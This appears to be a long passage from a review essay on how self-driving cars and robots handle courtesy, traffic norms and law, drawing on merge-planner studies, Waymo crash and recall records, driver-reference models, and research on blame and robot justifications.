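Sun and colleagues' planner merges well ahead of the other driver if it compares her situation with what it would be if the slip road were empty. If it compares her situation with what it would be if the car kept its speed, it merges just ahead, because she would have had a cost of 6 anyway and so no manoeuvre counts as discourteous. Schwarting and colleagues' formula favours merging well ahead, and Ren and colleagues' favours merging behind.

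Sun's formula, when it uses the car's absence as the baseline, ranks the manoeuvres here in the same order as Schwarting's, because her cost would have been zero without the car. In such cases λ has the same effect as the tangent of φ. If φ were below about 39°, the car would merge just ahead of her, and if it were above about 72°, the car would merge behind her.

Ren's formula differs because it measures the car's movement but not how much that movement inconveniences her. Speeding up barely inconveniences her, but it takes the car furthest from what she wants. The car would not choose it at any value of β, because merging just ahead is both better for the car and closer to the speed she wants. A planner of this kind can miss a solution that she hadn't thought of but would gladly accept.

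### Tests with human drivers

Simulated drivers cannot report that a car annoyed them. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) complain that researchers rarely assess interaction-aware planners from the perspective of the drivers who encounter them. They put 20 people in linked virtual-reality simulators and had them merge with each other and with an automated car. The car's planner predicted how people would react to it but had no courtesy term. The participants believed that every car had a human driver.

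The automated car behaved much like a person when judged by who went first, but people spent longer watching it and felt safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently, and one called the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". Collisions occurred in about 3 per cent of trials with the automated car and 1 per cent of those between humans. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions in total, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

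The study supports Sun and colleagues' worry that a planner can succeed at merging and still be unpleasant for other road users. It doesn't show that a courtesy term would help, because the team did not test a version with one. The simulator also had no mirrors, and most participants were students and researchers at a technical university.

The motorway-merging planner in *TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the car for being considerate to other drivers. It gives credit for being easy to predict and for a high probability that the driver behind will respond favourably. The team tested it with 36 drivers in a simulator, half of them aggressive and half defensive. They compared the planner with and without its trust mechanism in simulation, and the mechanism raised the average speed and made the ride smoother. This comparison measured efficiency and comfort, but not whether the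 drivers felt better treated.

Their measures can also count pressure as consideration. If a car cuts in so sharply that braking is the only sensible response, the driver behind will almost certainly brake, and a planner that counts braking as favourable would reward the car for cutting in. Their estimate of a driver's trust has a similar weakness. It is the probability that he is clearly moving either forward or back, so a driver who speeds up to shut the car out would seem as trusting as one who drops back to let it in.

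Asking the drivers on both sides of a merge would be more direct. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) does this with five pairs of drivers, who sit in linked simulators and rate each other's driving in questionnaires. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) studies 50 licensed drivers from New York City as they meet automated cars at a simulated intersection. One of these cars decides when to cross using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, so it may have learned their rudeness as well as their courtesy.

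### When a polite car meets impolite drivers

Millard-Ball used game theory in 2018 to argue that a car that always gives way encourages other road users to take advantage of it, because they do best by going first.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this on real roads. They searched recordings from Waymo cars for moments when a human driver cut in just in front of another vehicle, and found 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

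Drivers may be doing this to exploit the car, or because they have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably. The smallest gaps, under 5 metres, were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1 per cent of cases, compared with 14.4 per cent).

Another explanation is speed. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were typically going 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in front of human drivers. A vehicle that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, so it needs less of a gap. Alhuraish and colleagues instead describe the difference as a higher closing speed and take it as a sign that drivers expected the car to make room. The speed-matched comparison did not control for how much faster the vehicle cutting in was than the one behind it.

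The paper's distances are also inconsistent. Its median for the smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is larger than its median gap partway through, which is impossible. I would therefore treat the two-metre difference as weak evidence.

A field experiment they cite, by Soni and colleagues (2022), is consistent with this. Drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving.

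Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two metres of extra distance on motorways. The larger gap would make each cut-in safer, but it might also encourage more of them because it is easier to enter. They also ask whether such cars should vary their behaviour a little, so that nobody can count on them to yield. Other people may also restrain exploitation. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people deliver pizza on foot through traffic. The experiment varies whether bystanders break or follow the rules and whether an authority enforces them.

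Self-driving cars can take advantage of polite people as well. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a merging car that speeds up to see how others respond. One driver accelerates to shut it out, so it merges in front of a more conservative driver further back. The paper argues that this matches what people expect and so makes the car more acceptable. But testing drivers to find one who won't resist is different from accepting a gap that someone offers, and here the driver loses her place because she is considerate.

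### Whose wishes should count

Courtesy to one person can endanger another. Suppose a self-driving car stops in slow traffic so that an oncoming driver can turn left across its path. A cyclist is coming up from behind in the cycle lane on the car's right, and the car blocks the driver's view of him. The driver takes the stop as a signal to go and turns into the cyclist's path.

A courtesy term that covers only the turning driver would favour stopping. Sun and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the car was courteous to one human driver while a third vehicle waited behind it. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the favoured driver had passed. The team notes that this may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

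Including the cyclist in the calculation helps only partly. Suppose stopping spares the driver a penalty of 5 and gives the car a penalty of 1, and hitting the cyclist has a penalty of 1,000. If the chance of a collision is 2 per cent, the expected penalty of 20 outweighs the net benefit of 4, so the car would not stop. At 0.3 per cent the expected penalty is only 3, and the car would invite the driver to turn. A limit on risk like the one in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner could prevent this, provided it also covered risk that arises from what the driver does next.

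A courtesy to one driver can also delay many others slightly. Suppose that letting a driver out of a side road saves her 40 seconds and delays each driver behind the car by 5. With 12 cars behind, the total delay is 60 seconds, so the car should drive on. With six, it is 30 seconds, so the car should stop. Sun and colleagues' second alternative would work this way if the planner added up the inconvenience to everyone. Under the third alternative, the time she saves would not count, so the car would never let her out if even one driver was waiting behind.

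Neither sum includes how long she has already waited, or whether the car has just let three others out. Where two lanes merge, drivers often follow a norm of taking turns, which spreads the delay among them without anyone calculating it.

Some wishes of other road users should not count. For example, a self-driving car that stops at a red light delays a driver behind who wanted to run the light. Sun and colleagues' formula treats this delay as discourtesy if it compares the driver's situation with a road without the car. Ren and colleagues' penalty would likewise give the car an incentive to speed if a tailgater wanted it to.

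Ren and colleagues simulated a driver willing to collide. Adding the penalty reduced the car's departure from what he wanted (from 35.1 to 12.5 thousandths) and avoided a sudden retreat at the crossing. Giving way to him is sensible because he is dangerous, but the planner's estimate of risk should already reflect that danger. If the planner also showed him courtesy because of what he wanted, the most reckless drivers would get the most consideration.

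Ren and colleagues deliberately base the expected conduct on other drivers' intentions instead of traffic rules, and describe these intentions as tacit social norms. But one driver's wish is not a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense, because a norm needs a community's backing.

These cases suggest putting a propriety check around the courtesy term:

1. Predict what everyone will do, whether or not it is proper, and use this to estimate risk.
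2. Discard any manoeuvre that breaks a norm or exposes someone to too much risk, including through another person's reaction.
3. For the remaining manoeuvres, add up the inconvenience to everyone affected, but leave out the inconvenience of not being able to break a norm.
4. Choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total of the car's own cost and this inconvenience.

The check would still depend on which norms the designers gave the car. The car also can't detect why another driver is in a hurry. A tailgater may be taking a child to hospital, as in Malle's example of the drunk driver. Moving over when there is room takes little effort and helps the tailgater whether or not his hurry is justified, so the car doesn't have to determine his reason.

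## Crash safety, traffic law and expected behaviour on real roads

Most of the planners described so far have only run in simulation, but robotaxis already carry passengers through ordinary traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. The best documented are those of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They crash much less often than human drivers, but they have also driven past stopped school buses, entered closed lanes and tried to get round a police roadblock. Crash rates don't include such incidents unless the car hits something.

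### The crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 such crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

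The gap varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3 per cent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. The overall result does not depend on Waymo driving in safer cities. If human drivers had split their miles between the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.84, still three times Waymo's.

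The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the government, whereas people never tell the police about many real crashes. So the researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" or "maybe" in 64 of 372 cases. The descriptions were often vague and companies had blacked out parts of them, so the researchers must have misjudged some. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if they had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the other 308.

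The table gives crashes per million miles for some of the types they examined. A ratio below 1 favours Waymo.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit at an angle or from the side | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
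| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Crashes in which a car is hit from behind are the most relevant to expected behaviour, because braking for no apparent reason makes them more likely. Waymo's cars do not seem to be hit from behind more often than cars with human drivers, and may be hit less often. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to show much. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but that is also weak evidence, because at the human rate we would expect only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

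The study is a preprint, and it covers only Waymo because other companies do not publish comparable mileage. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which partly explains why they had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The figures for human drivers also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a deployment safe.

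The study also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. They started driving on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and much of their trouble in 2026 happened there.

### Passing school buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Most people would also consider this a moral norm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

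Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and move it to clear the road, which broke the law.

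The features had been there for some time, but this problem appeared only after an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began wrongly classifying the cars as obstructing buses that were waiting for children. A ranking of norms can therefore be wrong for a long time before a change elsewhere in the software exposes the error, so engineers need to retest a car's behaviour even when they haven't changed its rules.

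Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district in Austin had counted 19 cases, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

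Waymo's fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had failed, and most of the violations in question came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Some of these violations may have another cause.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Drivers must also keep out of lanes that road crews have closed. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger that month, said his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it.

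In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the car fails to detect that a norm applies, like the models in NormAct that overlooked a queue. In the second, it has the relevant information but ranks its aims badly. Better perception would fix only the first problem. Waymo says its update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

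The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car came to a traffic break on another freeway, where police cars were holding back the traffic behind them so that officers could clear debris. The car tried to get past until officers blocked it with their cars, and it then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

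The norm against passing police cars in a traffic break is partly law and partly custom. California law requires drivers to obey an officer's signals, but a patrol car moving slowly across several lanes is not a signal with a fixed meaning. Drivers infer from its movement, and from other drivers staying behind it, that they should not pass. A planner that treats the police cars as ordinary slow vehicles may try to pass them through a gap to save time.

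California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV cited both incidents but based its finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" on the repeated entries into construction zones, according to a statement in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

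On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. This recall followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed, so it kept its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it stopped at the line. Something then blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Human drivers know that an order to stop still holds when a lorry hides the officer who gave it. A propriety check needs to remember the order too, because if it tests a plan only against what the car can currently see, it may stop applying the order once the officer is hidden. Waymo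 completed a software update for this on 6 November.

### Customs, tickets and being in the way

A self-driving car can follow a sensible safety rule and still disturb people. In 2024, people living near a San Francisco parking lot complained that Waymo cars were honking at one another there at night. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, but had not anticipated how often this would happen in its own lots. The horn is meant to alert a person, and these cars were empty. Many places restrict horn use by law, but the neighbours objected because they were losing sleep, and Waymo changed the software.

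Stopping in traffic to let passengers in or out is harder to classify. It is often illegal, but people tolerate a taxi that does it for a few seconds on a quiet street. They are less patient if it blocks a bus or waits for a passenger who is still indoors. San Francisco issued Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, according to the city's transport agency, for offences that included obstructing traffic. That count does not separate the stops that bothered people from those that did not.

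A car can also obstruct traffic by being too cautious. Police1 also reports that driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections during a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025. California law requires drivers to treat a dead signal as a stop sign, so stopping is right at first. Drivers then take turns, partly by custom, and a car that never takes its turn blocks everyone behind it. Waiting may avoid a crash, but it could also block an ambulance.

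Before 1 July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because there was no driver to receive the ticket. They can now give the company a "notice of noncompliance", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

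These rules could give companies a stronger reason to obey the law, and the power to clear an area would help in an emergency. But the rules do little about driving that is legal but rude. For example, an officer can report a car for running a red light, but not for hesitating so long after another driver waves it through that the driver gives up and goes first.

### What video shows about ordinary traffic

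Recalls and tickets record conduct that officials noticed. Researchers who study video look for smaller failures, including ones that nobody would report. In *The Halting problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed publicly uploaded videos of Waymo cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving software, focusing on how road users yield to one another.

The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when someone else had yielded to them. Yielding requires each side to understand what the other is doing. Suppose a driver slows down to let a self-driving car out of a side road. If the car stays put, she may assume it isn't going to pull out and start moving again just as it does. Each movement might be cautious and legal, and a study that counts only crashes would miss the misunderstanding unless they collided.

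Studies of this kind go through short recordings action by action. *Walking with Robots* (2026) does this with robots in a transit space. It draws on conversation analysis, a method sociologists developed to study how people take turns in speech. The paper aims to document things people see but don't usually notice, such as how they adjust their step to let someone by. The researchers say they are not trying to evaluate the robots.

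The method shows how a misunderstanding develops, but not how common it is, because people are more likely to upload a video of a car getting stuck than one of an uneventful trip. The 2023 recordings also show cars running software that its makers have since changed. A more representative study would sample from everything the cars' own cameras record, ask the other drivers involved what they had expected, and count how often the car did something else.

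### The careful and competent driver

Several regulators have based their standard for how well a self-driving car should drive on an imaginary good driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, refers to a "competent and careful" driver where it covers which collisions such a system should prevent.

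This standard is higher than the average in the IIHS comparison, which includes drunk drivers, but it mainly concerns safety. The British Act has a separate test for legality, which requires the vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act has no similar test for considerate driving, although human drivers in Britain can be prosecuted for driving without reasonable consideration for others.

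Applying the standard to a particular incident means working out what the imaginary driver would have done, and Waymo has built computer models to do this. Its older model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Scanlon (2026) reports that NIEON prevented collisions in 10 of 16 simulated conflicts, while Waymo's driving software prevented them in 12. A difference of two cases in 16 could easily be due to chance.

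In 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people and animals act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe. A driver expects an open road and prefers it to a crash. When an oncoming car drifts into her lane, she looks for an action that will make what she sees match what she expects and prefers again. The theory describes this as minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of surprise.

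At each moment, the model goes through these steps:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how quickly it appears to grow. The model therefore misses small differences in speed at long distances, as people do.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving preference to those that follow traffic norms.
3. It uses Residual Information, the measure of surprise from Waymo's earlier work, to determine how badly its current plan suits these possibilities. It adds up this surprise over time.
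4. If the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan by choosing the best of a limited number of options. Otherwise, it continues with the old one.

In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan. Moving its simulated foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds more, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

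The researchers compared the model with people when the vehicle ahead braked, when an oncoming vehicle crossed into the driver's lane, and when a vehicle turned right at an intersection without yielding. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations and kept the same settings for the third, where its typical reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's. This is good evidence that the model describes how people react in such conflicts, although each involved only one other vehicle and the human data for the last two came from driving simulators.

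When the oncoming vehicle headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and so did the model in 82.3 per cent of runs. The model crashed partly because it expected the other driver to return to his own lane, as he should. When the researchers removed this trust in norms, the model reacted earlier and avoided nearly every crash at the intersection. But it also became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, where it had to plan for vehicles that might swerve at any moment. Drivers who trust one another to keep the rules can get through traffic efficiently, but they react late when someone breaks them.

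It is less clear that the model represents a careful and competent driver. Waymo (2026) describes the Reference Driver that way, but Schumann and colleagues fitted their model to what people did in the experiments, including their crashes. When they let the model consider ten times as many options, its collision rate with the oncoming vehicle fell from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent. The data cannot show which version is competent, so regulators would have to decide. Waymo employs several of the paper's authors and uses the Reference Driver to assess its own cars, so it would help if an independent body chose the settings.

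The Reference Driver is a benchmark for responses to conflicts and does not check whether a vehicle's behaviour is proper. It uses norms to predict what the other vehicle will do. It prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, drive smoothly, avoid collisions, leave enough room and gain useful information. None of these preferences would keep it behind a school bus on an empty street. Waymo says the approach could extend to other interactions between road users, but a model of how people usually behave would have to leave out their bad habits.

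### A solid line and a stalled car

Law and custom can conflict even when a self-driving car's software is working correctly. Suppose the car comes up behind a van that has broken down on a narrow road, where the law forbids drivers to cross the solid centre line. Human drivers would look ahead, cross the line and go round.

There are good reasons for the car to wait. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake, and the car may have no information about why this one is there. If a company lets its software decide which laws to break, that decision applies to thousands of cars at once. The car may also have misinterpreted the scene, since the van could be waiting for a child to cross or be the last vehicle in a queue. The Waymo car at the traffic break was also trying to get round slow vehicles that seemed to be in its way.

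The argument for crossing the line is that it exists to prevent head-on collisions, so waiting protects nobody if the road ahead is clear. Waiting can also create danger, because the drivers behind have to pass the car as well as the van and spend longer on the wrong side of the road. Most of them would expect the car to go. If the tow truck takes two hours to reach the van, a car that waits behind it will block the road all that time for no good reason.

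Whether the car can pass the van safely depends heavily on how far it can see. Suppose it needs 25 metres to pull out, pass the van and return, at 20 kilometres per hour. That takes 4.5 seconds, in which an oncoming vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 63 metres. The car therefore needs a clear view of at least 88 metres, or about 115 with a two-second margin. If a bend limits its view to 60 metres, it should stay where it is and call for help.

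If the car can see far enough ahead, crossing the line seems better, provided it has first waited to check that the van is not just pausing and has looked for cones, officers and people on foot. But the exception should preferably be in the law rather than in the company's software, so that the company knows what the car may do and everyone else knows what to expect. Britain's Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the way is clear. Where the law has no such exception, the company could ask the regulator for one and have a person in its control room approve each crossing in the meantime.

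### Do operators run a propriety check?

No operator seems to have publicly described a propriety check separate from its motion planner, though one may exist, since companies keep most of their software secret. The recall filings give the clearest public view of how Waymo's cars handle norms. They show that norms such as not holding up a bus compete with other aims when the software decides what the car will do, but not whether anything checks that decision.

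A separate check might have prevented the early school-bus violations. The cars in that recall had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so they had presumably detected its signals. A rule against moving off while the lights were flashing would have kept them there, even if the new predictions implied that they were in the way. Such a rule would belong in a list of impermissible actions like the one Scheutz and Malle added to DIARC.

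The same check would have been less useful in the construction zones. It could have stopped a car that saw the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, but not one that never recognised the closure. For the traffic break, someone would have had to think of the rule in advance, or the car would have had to infer it from the other drivers, who were all staying behind the police.

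## Blame and justification when a norm is broken

A robot that checks every action in advance will still break norms, because sometimes every option breaks one. Rob, the care robot, had to choose between giving medicine without permission and leaving his patient in pain. A self-driving car with an ambulance behind it may have to cut in front of someone in the next lane to make way. The people affected can fairly ask why. Scheutz and colleagues therefore hold that a robot facing such a dilemma must be able to justify its choice, so that it can respond to any blame.

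### Explanations, justifications, excuses and apologies

Suppose the kitchen robot carries a knife past the cook's back without calling out, and she turns round and jumps. It could answer her in several ways:

- An explanation tells her why it happened: "I took the shortest way to the table."
- A justification appeals to a norm that made the act acceptable: "The baby is asleep next to you, and calling out would have woken him."
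- An excuse concedes that something went wrong but gives her a reason to blame the robot less: "I did call out, but my loudspeaker has failed."
- An apology accepts the blame: "I should have warned you. I'm sorry."

The explanation may be true and still annoy her, because it shows that the robot put saving itself a few seconds ahead of not startling her. The justification is better, but it fails if the robot had an acceptable alternative. The robot could have waited by the door until she turned round, without startling her or waking the baby.

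Malle and Scheutz write in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that people decide how much to blame someone by considering what the person caused, whether it was intentional, what the person was thinking, and what they could and should have done differently. One of their examples is Sharon, who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. About 75 per cent of people think she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the act looks like deliberate theft, though some will accept her reason as a partial justification. If they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, she has an excuse. Only Sharon knows which account is true, whereas a robot's reasons could be in its records, where other people can check them.

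### Do people blame robots as they blame humans?

Many of the experiments use dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

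In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found evidence of this asymmetry in three more studies, where the choice was between one death and four. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz then compared Japanese and American participants in two experiments and reported parallel blame judgments.

The size of the difference is less certain. Malle and Scheutz write that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, whereas *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarizes early results as showing almost equal blame for the two. It also cites a study led by Komatsu in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected whether people thought the act was wrong. That does not directly contradict the other findings, since people can think two agents acted equally wrongly and still blame one more.

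People sometimes blame humans more for not acting than for acting. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an autonomous drone or an AI program about equally for either choice. Perhaps they saw the pilot, but not the machines, as a soldier with a duty to carry out the mission.

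Small changes in a story can also change how people judge a robot. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, the first versions of the stories described what the robot was thinking, and people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed: people attributed more intention to the robot and praised it more when the consequences were good.

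The evidence on self-driving cars is mixed too. *Low-rank human-like agents* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash. In another, people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

Most of these studies concern deaths and serious crashes, and people may react quite differently to a robot that startles a cook or a car that blocks a side road. The dilemma experiments still suggest that people may blame a robot for standing by, so Rob's designers could not assume that he would escape blame by letting the script fail.

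### What a justification changes

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Explanations said only why the robot acted, while justifications also named the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers replicated the effect and extended it to further cases.

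They conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act while still appreciating its general ability to make decisions. Similarly, a patient's daughter may disagree with a doctor's decision to stop a treatment but still trust him because he clearly took her father's pain seriously. A robot's justification can therefore be useful even if it doesn't persuade people that the act was right.

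Other attempts to repair trust have had less consistent results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes a study in which none of the strategies fully restored trust in a robot's integrity, although the robot kept committing violations, which may have left too little time for trust to recover. Timing may also matter. In a simulated emergency, fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after a violation rather than during it.

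*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how a person's trust changes after a robot fails. If the robot gives a long explanation, high trust stays high with a probability of 0.74, and low trust becomes high with a probability of 0.10. If it apologises and promises to do better, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.04. If a person starts with high trust and the robot fails twice, the chance that trust is high at the end is about 57 per cent with a long explanation after each failure (0.74² + 0.26 × 0.10) and about 46 per cent with an apology and promise each time.

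Denial kept trust higher than any of these, because the robot shifted the blame onto something else. The researchers advise against denial when the robot is at fault. Their result also shows why trust is a bad measure of an account's quality. A company that adjusted its robots' replies to maximize customers' trust might end up with robots that lied about their mistakes.

An explanation must also be believable coming from a robot. In a study by Vonasch and colleagues (2026), a person or robot offered people a cookie plus two dollars, and explained this odd offer by saying it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot. They suspected more hidden costs, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A driverless car would probably gain little by explaining a violation with a human motive, such as being in a hurry to get home.

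### How a robot can give its real reasons

Software can easily write a plausible justification afterwards for whatever the robot did. Suppose the kitchen robot passed the cook silently, and its camera detected the sleeping baby only afterwards. The baby would still be a reason to have kept quiet, but the robot did not keep quiet because of the baby. To give a true justification, the robot must record at the time which options it considered, which norms each would break, and why it put one norm above another. An execution trace like the one in DIARC is a natural place to keep this record.

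Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, built a module that produces such accounts for a simulated taxi. The taxi learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and collecting rewards, in this case for delivering passengers. The module gives it four duties:

- If it has a passenger, it must be at the destination.
- While it isn't there, it must head towards it.
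- In an emergency, it must be at a safe place.
- While it isn't there, it must head towards one.

The first two promote a value called Duty, and the others promote Safety. Under further rules, a hurricane counts as an emergency, and a shelter counts as a safe place, as does home if there is no risk of flooding.

Before each move, the module works as follows:

1. It lists the facts that would be true after each available move.
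2. A logic program derives the duties that would apply.
3. For each move, the module counts the duties left unfulfilled and the prohibitions broken. It keeps the moves with the lowest total.
4. If several moves are left and they all break something, it compares the values at stake.
5. The taxi chooses from the moves that remain.

In the worked example, a passenger asks to go east towards a hotel during a hurricane, and the taxi goes west.

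| Duty | If it goes east | If it goes west |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards a safe place | Broken | Kept |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards the destination | Kept | Broken |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

The count is a tie, so the choice depends on the ranking of values. The passenger may ask for a contrastive explanation, such as why the taxi went west instead of east. In ordinary English, the module's answer is that there is a hurricane, so the taxi must get to safety, and the shelter is to the west. Going west breaks the duty to head for the hotel, but going east would break the duty to head for safety, and Safety ranks above Duty.

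This is a justification because it names the norm that was broken and the one that took priority. To get it, Neufeld and van Berkel had to remove a rule from their full system that permits the taxi not to be at its destination in an emergency. With that rule, going west would break one duty and going east would break two, so the taxi would go west without needing the ranking. The passenger would then hear about an exception to the rules, which is easier to accept than a broken rule.

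In the printed version of the value test, a move opposes Safety if the taxi is not at a safe place afterwards. By that rule, moving west and moving east both oppose Safety, but the printed output lists west as promoting it. The program that produced the output presumably checks which way the taxi is heading.

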